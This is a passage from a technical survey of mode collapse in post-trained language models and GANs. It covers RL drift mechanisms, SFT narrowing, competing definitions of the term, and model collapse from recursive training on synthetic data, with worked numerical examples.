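Asking for probabilities did not help either model here, although it slightly helped Llama on simple questions with a fixed list of correct answers. The two studies used different list prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues asked for five creative pieces at a time, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as the model could produce. In long lists, the answers also became shorter, and those near the end were worse.

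When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. This would increase variety whatever had caused the narrowing. The success of list prompts therefore shows that the model can still produce many alternatives, but it is weak evidence about whether typicality bias made them rare.

### Drift during training

The formula for π* describes the model that training should produce, but real training may produce a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to say 1 or 2 and gave both answers the same reward, so the optimal model would have kept the base model's ratio between them. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, which the base model favoured, but others ended on 2. No value of β can reverse the order of two answers with equal rewards, so something in the training process must have reversed it in the runs that ended on 2.

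Sinha, Elango and Liu offer a possible mechanism in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a model that has one adjustable logit per answer and improves its average reward by small gradient steps. Let a_i be the advantage of answer i, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

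d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose A and B are both correct, with a reward of 1, and the model currently gives A 30% of the time, B 20% and wrong answers 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. But A's term (its probability times its advantage) is 0.15 and B's is 0.10, because training reinforces an answer each time it appears and A appears more often. A's lead over B therefore grows, although B is equally good.

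If the wrong answers behave as a single alternative, the split between A and B under this equation moves from 60/40 to about 83/17 by the time wrong answers fall to 1%, and to about 93/7 by the time they fall to 0.1%. The drift then slows because the advantages approach zero as the average reward approaches 1. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which overstates it in this case. If all answers had the same reward from the start, the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

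They attribute the drift to the objective, but the average reward in this example is the same for every split between A and B. The preference for A comes from the gradient steps on the logits. They also claim that the equation holds when training includes a KL penalty. It can't hold unchanged, because the penalty adds a term that pulls the split back towards 60/40.

A small experiment by Sinha and colleagues supports the mechanism. They trained a model to move through a grid to either of two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. If every path had stayed equally likely, the model would have reached the first endpoint 83% of the time. With GRPO and an entropy bonus, it reached that endpoint nearly 100% of the time, although it had found both endpoints early in training.

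Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's frequency in the current group of samples. If six of ten samples give A and three give B, each A gets a reward of 1/0.6, or 1.67, and each B gets 1/0.3, or 3.33. Both answers then receive a total of 10, so A has no advantage from being more common. In theory, the model ends up giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward.

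On HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems that each have many valid solutions, the correction greatly increased the share of valid solutions that the models found:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These problems suit the method because a program can tell when two solutions are the same. In free text, almost every answer is unique, so each answer in a group of ten would have a frequency of 1/10, and dividing by it would affect all ten equally. Making probabilities proportional to reward can also be undesirable. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and 1,000 mediocre ones have rewards of 0.1 each, the mediocre answers make up 99% of the output.

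Turner and Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also blamed the way training updates the model. In their example, a model continues the words "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Training subtracts an estimate of the expected reward from the reward received, and adds the difference to the logit of the chosen word. If the estimate always equals the latest reward, the following can happen:

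1. The estimate starts at 0 and the words are equally likely. The model picks "wedding", whose logit rises by 1. The probability of "wedding" is now 73%, and the estimate is 1.
2. The model picks "party", whose logit falls by 0.5. "Wedding" rises to 82%, and the estimate drops to 0.5.
3. The model picks "wedding" again. The reward beats the estimate by 0.5, so "wedding" rises to 88%.

Each return to "party" lowers the reward estimate, so the reward for the next "wedding" exceeds it by more, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 100%. Turner and Einhorn proposed subtracting a separate estimate for each word. Once the model has learned the reward for "wedding", it gets no further reinforcement for using the word. In this simple setting, each logit rises by the word's reward and then stops, which leaves "wedding" at 62%. The resulting distribution is exactly π* with β = 1, reached without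 a KL penalty.

The method's first test was inconclusive. A small network that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move settled on one strategy under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the new method it kept a mixture of moves, but the mixture differed between runs and may have been drifting towards pure chance. Turner and Einhorn did not compare the methods on a working language model.

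Commenters objected that the oscillating estimate comes from an unrealistic learning rate and doesn't cause collapse. The formula is consistent with the second objection. With no penalty and unequal rewards, an exact estimate would still send the higher-scoring word towards 100%, because that maximises the average reward. Another commenter noted that some collapse is desirable, as when the alternatives are saving a life and committing murder. Turner later wrote that new evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

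Cui and colleagues studied a related effect in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). When training changes the logits slightly, the entropy changes by approximately

−Cov(log π, change in logit)

where Cov is the covariance under the model's own probabilities. Entropy therefore falls when training mostly raises answers that are already likely. If a model gives two answers 80% and 20% of the time, raising the logit of the common answer by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02 nats, and raising that of the rare answer increases it by about the same amount. In RLVR, a competent model's likeliest answers are often the correct ones, so training usually lowers the entropy.

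The loss of diversity can then reinforce itself. A correct method with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 98% of groups of 16 samples. It receives no reward in those groups, while training raises the probability of the methods that did appear.

### A narrow set of example answers

None of these mechanisms can explain a loss that occurs before reinforcement learning or preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its post-training. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so the model had lost more than half of its diversity before it learned from any preference pairs.

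SFT can narrow a model by working as intended, because a model that closely fits a narrow set of examples becomes narrow too. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested two predictions of this explanation in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They found that models that fitted the post-training data more closely wrote less varied stories, and that training on more examples of the same kind reduced variety further.

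The explanation may also account for a surprising effect of size. Springer and colleagues had models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories, and used a language model to label each story's location, genre, main character and five other features. The stories became more varied with size in base models but less varied in instruction-tuned ones, possibly because a larger network can fit the example answers more closely, including their lack of variety. However, the instruction-tuned models were the developers' public versions, which had also gone through preference training, so SFT may not be the only cause.

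Springer and colleagues' remedy separates what a text is about from how the model writes it:

1. During pretraining, each document follows a short annotation that lists features such as its topic, the type of action and the people involved. The model learns to predict both the annotation and the document.
2. During SFT, the model sees a prompt, an annotation and an example answer, but training adjusts it only to predict the answer better.
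3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first samples an annotation and then writes an answer to fit it.

The aim is to keep the variety of the pretraining data in the choice of topic, while the style and quality of the answer come from SFT. On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the diversity gap between an ordinary fine-tuned model and its base model.

The method has to start during pretraining, so a developer can't simply apply it to an existing assistant. SFT skips the annotations when it calculates the loss, but it can still affect them because it changes the weights that produce them. The results suggest that the annotations remain varied, at least after SFT. Preference training could still narrow them if raters consistently preferred answers on certain topics.

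### Where the predictions differ

Several of these explanations can be true of the same model. SFT determines the reference model, which may already be narrow when reinforcement learning starts. If it is, the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to that narrow distribution. Typicality bias and disagreement among raters affect the rewards in the formula for π*, so they add to the effect of a weak penalty.

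The explanations based on raters don't predict narrowing when a program gives every correct answer the same reward. Output narrowed under this condition in the 1-or-2 experiment, so at least one other mechanism must exist. Raters may still have a large effect in ordinary RLHF, where both mechanisms could operate.

The formula for π* conflicts more sharply with the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. Suppose researchers train many copies of one model with a KL penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, changing only the random seed. If training reaches π*, every copy should keep the reference model's ratio between those answers, but if early luck and repeated reinforcement decide the result, different copies should settle on different answers. The runs that ended on 2 point towards drift, but that experiment had only two possible answers, and it doesn't show how often drift changes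 which answer a model settles on in ordinary tasks.

Typicality bias also implies that, among equally good answers, the base model's favourites should survive. The random numbers from text-davinci-002 don't fit this, since that model favoured 97 and its base model did not. The new favourite more likely came from the example answers used to fine-tune it.

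## What the term means in different hands, and the other "collapses"

Researchers who disagree about the cause of mode collapse are often explaining different things. What a writer means by the term depends on the target distribution, what counts as a mode, and whether the developers wanted the narrowing. Only the choice of modes is open to dispute for a GAN trained on photographs, but all three are unsettled for an assistant. The target could be the base model's answers, the answers a group of people would give, or every answer with a high reward. A mode could be an exact text, a joke, or a type of joke.

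Writers use the term in at least six senses. Goodfellow defines mode collapse in terms of the generator's inputs, while *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) defines it by the parts of the data the generator misses. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's website, includes post-trained models that pull different requests towards one theme. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for variety, uses the term for reinforcement learning that keeps only a few of the best answers. It also attributes sameness across models to this narrowing.

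| Sense | Words from a source | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Many inputs lead to one output | "map several different input z values to the same output point" | Goodfellow |
| Modes of the data are missing | "samples from only a few modes of the data distribution" | *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* |
| Answers to one prompt have low entropy | "repeat, or resemble one another, more often than samples from the population" | Skobelev and colleagues |
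| One theme appears whatever the prompt | "subtly steering non-rhyming inputs towards rhyming" | *Generative AI mode collapse* |
| Reinforcement learning keeps few of many equally good outcomes | "a small set of high-reward responses while suppressing equally valid alternatives" | *Forty Shades of Blue* |
| Different models give the same answers | "inter-model homogeneity on open-ended prompts" | *Forty Shades of Blue* |

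### An assistant with one joke

If an assistant sampled at temperature 1 answers every request for a joke with the same pun about atoms, it has collapsed in both of those senses, because every random draw leads to the same text and the answers have zero entropy. But by the same two tests, an assistant that always names Paris as the capital of France has collapsed too.

Whether modes are missing depends on which data the assistant's output is compared with. The assistant leaves out nearly all the jokes in its pretraining text. But if its fine-tuning examples contained only this pun, it is missing no modes from the data it was last trained on.

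In the reinforcement-learning sense, whether this counts as mode collapse depends on the rewards. If a thousand other jokes would get the same reward as the pun, training has suppressed equally good alternatives. But if the pun gets 0.90 and the next best joke gets 0.89, the assistant has just learned to give the answer with the highest reward.

Testing for the other two senses takes more than one prompt and one model. If the assistant also brings atoms into recipes and poems, one theme dominates its output. If 25 companies' assistants each repeat a different joke, each has zero entropy, but together they produce 25 jokes. If all 25 draw evenly from the same 50 jokes, each assistant is fairly varied, but people who use different assistants hear the same jokes.

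Changing what counts as a mode can reverse the verdict even when the target stays the same. Suppose another assistant tells 100 different puns equally often, while people tell jokes of many kinds, and two people tell the same joke 2% of the time. Two of the assistant's jokes match 1% of the time, so its collision ratio R is 0.5 and it is more varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues' measure can also use a similarity score between 0 and 1 in place of exact matches. If two different puns count as half alike, and two different human jokes as one-tenth alike on average, the mean similarity is 0.505 for the assistant and 0.118 for people, so R is 4.3, which indicates severe collapse.

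### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Skobelev and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its answers resemble one another more than the target's do. The assistant that always names Paris has an R of 1, because nearly everyone gives that answer. But their definition sets no threshold and doesn't require a missing mode, so small errors in a model's probabilities can count as collapse. They write the expected collision probability of a fitted model q as

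E[C(q)] = C(p) + variance + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ p(x) b(x)

Here p is the target, the variance measures how much the fitted probabilities differ between repeated training runs, and b(x) is the average error in the probability of x. Suppose the target is an even split, and half of the runs end at 60/40 and half at 40/60. The average error is zero and every run keeps both options, but the collision probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The last term can lower the collision probability. If the target is 90/10 and the model produces each option half the time, the four terms are 0.82, 0, 0.32 and −0.64. They add up to 0.50, which is below the target's 0.82, so the model is too varied.

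The definition in *Forty Shades of Blue* requires a way to decide which answers are equally good, but not a sample of human answers. The paper's training method, MoDA, scores five of the original model's answers to each prompt and uses the scores to set a minimum quality. The model being trained then answers the prompt six times, once under each of six numbered roles. Only answers above the minimum earn an extra reward for differing from the most similar of the other five.

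After this training, 100 answers from Qwen3-8B to "Name a shade of blue" included 40 different shades, up from 18 before. The trained model answered under different roles, so part of this variety comes from the different prompts. When the user leaves out the role, the model is supposed to give its usual single answer, which suits questions such as "When is Einstein's birthday?"

Karouzos and colleagues prefer the term "diversity collapse", which several papers on fine-tuned image generators also use. They apply it when models "produce more uniform outputs than their base counterparts". This definition doesn't mention modes or causes. But it compares a model with its base model, so the loss of wrong answers counts as collapse until a further calculation separates it out.

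Even an ordinary success of post-training counts as collapse under some of these definitions but not others. Asked for a joke, a base model may continue with forum comments, an advertisement or another request, and post-training removes those continuations. Karouzos and colleagues count this loss as part of diversity collapse. The definition in *Forty Shades of Blue* excludes it because the lost answers would earn low rewards. Skobelev and colleagues' definition excludes it if the people in the comparison also answer only with jokes. *Generative AI mode collapse* excludes it too, because the page reserves the term for losses beyond those needed to make an assistant.

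### Keeping or dropping the GAN term

One argument for keeping the term "mode collapse" is that users of both GANs and assistants see outputs that are good individually but repeat one another. The mathematics is also related, since training against a fixed reward model or a fixed discriminator pushes a model towards producing only the highest-scoring output. Some remedies are similar too. MoDA compares answers within a group, much as minibatch discrimination compares images within a batch.

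Even for GANs, the term has never implied a shared cause. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) shows with small examples that collapse can come from a discriminator whose slope changes abruptly, or from numerical errors that build up because training takes finite steps. Restricting the term to one mechanism would therefore exclude some collapsed GANs.

The main argument for dropping the term is that reinforcement learning has no data distribution to match. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a model can reach the optimum of its objective and still give only one answer. Christiano also pointed out, in his comments on janus's post, that some of the narrowing is wanted.

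Language models trained on a fixed reward model also have no adversary, so they can settle on one answer. They therefore lack the generator's switching from mode to mode that *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes as "a key symptom of mode collapse".

The formal definition in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* doesn't carry over to text either. It counts a generator as collapsed when the generator assigns positive probability to a single point. This works for images if pixel values are continuous, because two independent photographs then have no chance of matching exactly. But texts are discrete, and a language model assigns positive probability to every text it can write, so every language model would count as collapsed.

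These objections apply more to using the term without stating a target than to using it at all. "Mode collapse" fits text-davinci-002's die rolls well, because the target is a fair die, which lands on six one time in six, and the model rolled a six 73% of the time. When researchers know only that a model's outputs are less varied than its base model's, "diversity collapse" is more accurate because it doesn't imply that the model has failed to match a target.

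### Model collapse

Model collapse develops over several generations of models. The first model trains on human data, the second trains on the first one's output, and so on. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described the effect in a 2023 preprint. Their 2024 paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, separates an early stage, in which models lose rare events, from a late stage, in which the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. The paper attributes model collapse to finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

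Finite samples alone can cause it. Suppose each model reproduces the word frequencies in its training sample perfectly and then generates a sample of the same size for the next model. A word that occurs once in a large corpus has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample, and once absent it can't return. It has a 73% chance of disappearing by the fifth generation, compared with about 4% for a word that occurs ten times. More generally, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to its original count.

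In the end, only one outcome remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original probability, so a word that starts with a 1% share has a 1% chance. The process therefore has no built-in bias toward the most likely outcome, unlike reward training, which favours the highest-scoring one.

Model collapse can also occur when there is only one mode to begin with. If each generation fits a bell curve to n draws from the previous one, the curve's width shrinks to zero, which takes roughly n generations according to Suresh and colleagues. Yet the squared distance between the fitted and original curves, averaged over many repetitions, grows without limit because the centre drifts. This average depends heavily on a few runs in which the curve becomes very wide, while in almost every run the curve becomes very narrow. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model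 Collapse* (2025) argues that developers should care about the probable result of a single run, since they can't afford to train a large model many times.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's small language model OPT-125M on Wikipedia text. The model predicted the next 64 tokens after each passage in the training set, and they trained the next generation on these predictions. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers led to a list of jackrabbits in different colours. Later models produced more text that was likely under the original model, but also some that the original would almost never have produced. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each generation limited the damage to a slight drop in performance.

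This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the researchers generated the text with beam search, which itself makes text more repetitive. They tried to rule out repetition as the cause by penalising it, and the later models became even worse. But the penalty doesn't undo beam search's preference for probable text.

### Replacing or accumulating data

In the simplest experiments, each model's output replaces all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the output to the earlier data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on short children's stories. Replacing the data raised the error on held-out stories with each generation, while adding to it kept the error steady or lowered it.

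Accumulation also gives each model more data, so a control experiment used a new, purely synthetic dataset each time that grew just as fast. The error still rose, though more slowly. A simple theory of linear models gives the same ranking. The table shows the error after a number of generations, as a multiple of the first model's error. The figures for accumulation are upper limits.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
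|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The three columns come from summing 1, 1/i and 1/i² over the generations i. Only the last sum has a finite limit, π²/6, or about 1.64.

Variety can be lost even when the average error is low. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on photographs of faces, replacing the data led to what they called "complete mode collapse", in which every sample showed much the same face. Accumulating the data preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

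*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks to zero. Much of the conflict comes from the definition of collapse. An error that levels off at 1.64 times its original value is bounded, but it is still higher than it would have been with real data alone.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three define it as an increase in the average error on real data, whether a catastrophic increase, any increase, or one without limit. A fourth concerns how much extra data improves a model. The other four describe changes in the distribution: variance vanishes, modes are lost or blended, rare events disappear, or new output appears that real data would never contain. They note that some writers call the loss or blending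 of modes "mode collapse".

They also describe two groups who drew opposite conclusions from the same chart, in which the FID of a StyleGAN2 model doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that error is unlikely to grow without limit in practice, since existing internet data remains available after a model is trained, but that models will lose some rare data and modes. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this is not an independent assessment of those experiments. The faces without glasses support the warning about rare features.

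They also argue that total collapse would take trillions of generations, using a formula in which the time is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original data. This formula overstates the time for very varied data. In the simple model, each sampled item copies one item from the previous generation, so all the items in a sample of size D descend from a single item after about 2D generations on average, however varied the original data were. With a quadrillion tokens, this is still far too long to matter, but words that occur only a few times can disappear within a handful of generations.

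More recent work studies arrangements between full replacement and full accumulation. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) trains each generation on fixed amounts of new real data and its parent's output, and estimates the probability of losing rare modes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that train on one another. A model in such a network can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as the data come from a stable source.

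### Whether model collapse is a mechanism of mode collapse

Repeated training on synthetic data can cause mode collapse, among other faults. It can leave a model with a single mode, as it did with the faces. But model collapse in its broader senses also includes new errors, a drifting average and smaller gains from extra data, none of which requires a missing mode. The common description of model collapse as one mechanism of mode collapse is therefore only partly right.

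The influence also runs the other way, because narrow output gives the next model narrow training data. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replacing the data raised the error faster when the models generated stories at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.

*Generative AI mode collapse* suggests a related way for narrowing to spread. Developers train new models on text from ChatGPT, often on purpose, so even a model that has never had RLHF can imitate ChatGPT's narrow style. This takes only one generation and doesn't depend on copying errors, because the new model becomes narrow by imitating its source accurately.

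### Entropy collapse, representation collapse and other near-namesakes

Entropy collapse is a sharp fall in the entropy of a model's output probabilities, usually during reinforcement learning. It often accompanies a loss of variety but isn't the same thing. Entropy also falls when a model becomes confident in the only right answer, and it can stay high even if every story the model writes ends in a wedding.

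Representation collapse occurs in networks that learn to turn inputs into embeddings, often without labels. A collapsed network gives different inputs nearly the same embedding, losing the information that distinguishes them. Such a network need not generate anything, but if researchers used it to measure the variety in a set of answers, even very different answers would look alike.

Neural collapse occurs late in a classifier's training, when the features of examples in each class converge on the class average. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes it as often beneficial. Posterior collapse occurs when a variational autoencoder's decoder ignores the latent codes, and it can happen without making the output less varied.

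Knowledge collapse concerns a whole society. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) defines it as "the continuous narrowing down of ideas". A single model can also process its own output repeatedly without retraining. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from model collapse because the weights never change, and notes that variety between sentences may even increase.

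### Overfitting and memorisation

Mode collapse differs from overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples much better than new examples from the same distribution. A mode-collapsed model fits both badly, because both contain modes it has dropped.

Memorisation means a model reproduces training examples instead of generating new ones. It can happen without any loss of modes. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) cites a proof that the exact optimum of a diffusion model's denoising objective can only reproduce training images. A model at this optimum would have memorised the whole training set but would still cover all its modes. In contrast, the GANs that Arora and Zhang tested had lost variety without simply memorising the data.

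The two faults can also occur together. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes research that treats model collapse as a shift from generalisation to memorisation, with shrinking variety. Researchers can tell the faults apart by comparing a model's outputs with one another to find repetition, and with the training examples to find copies.
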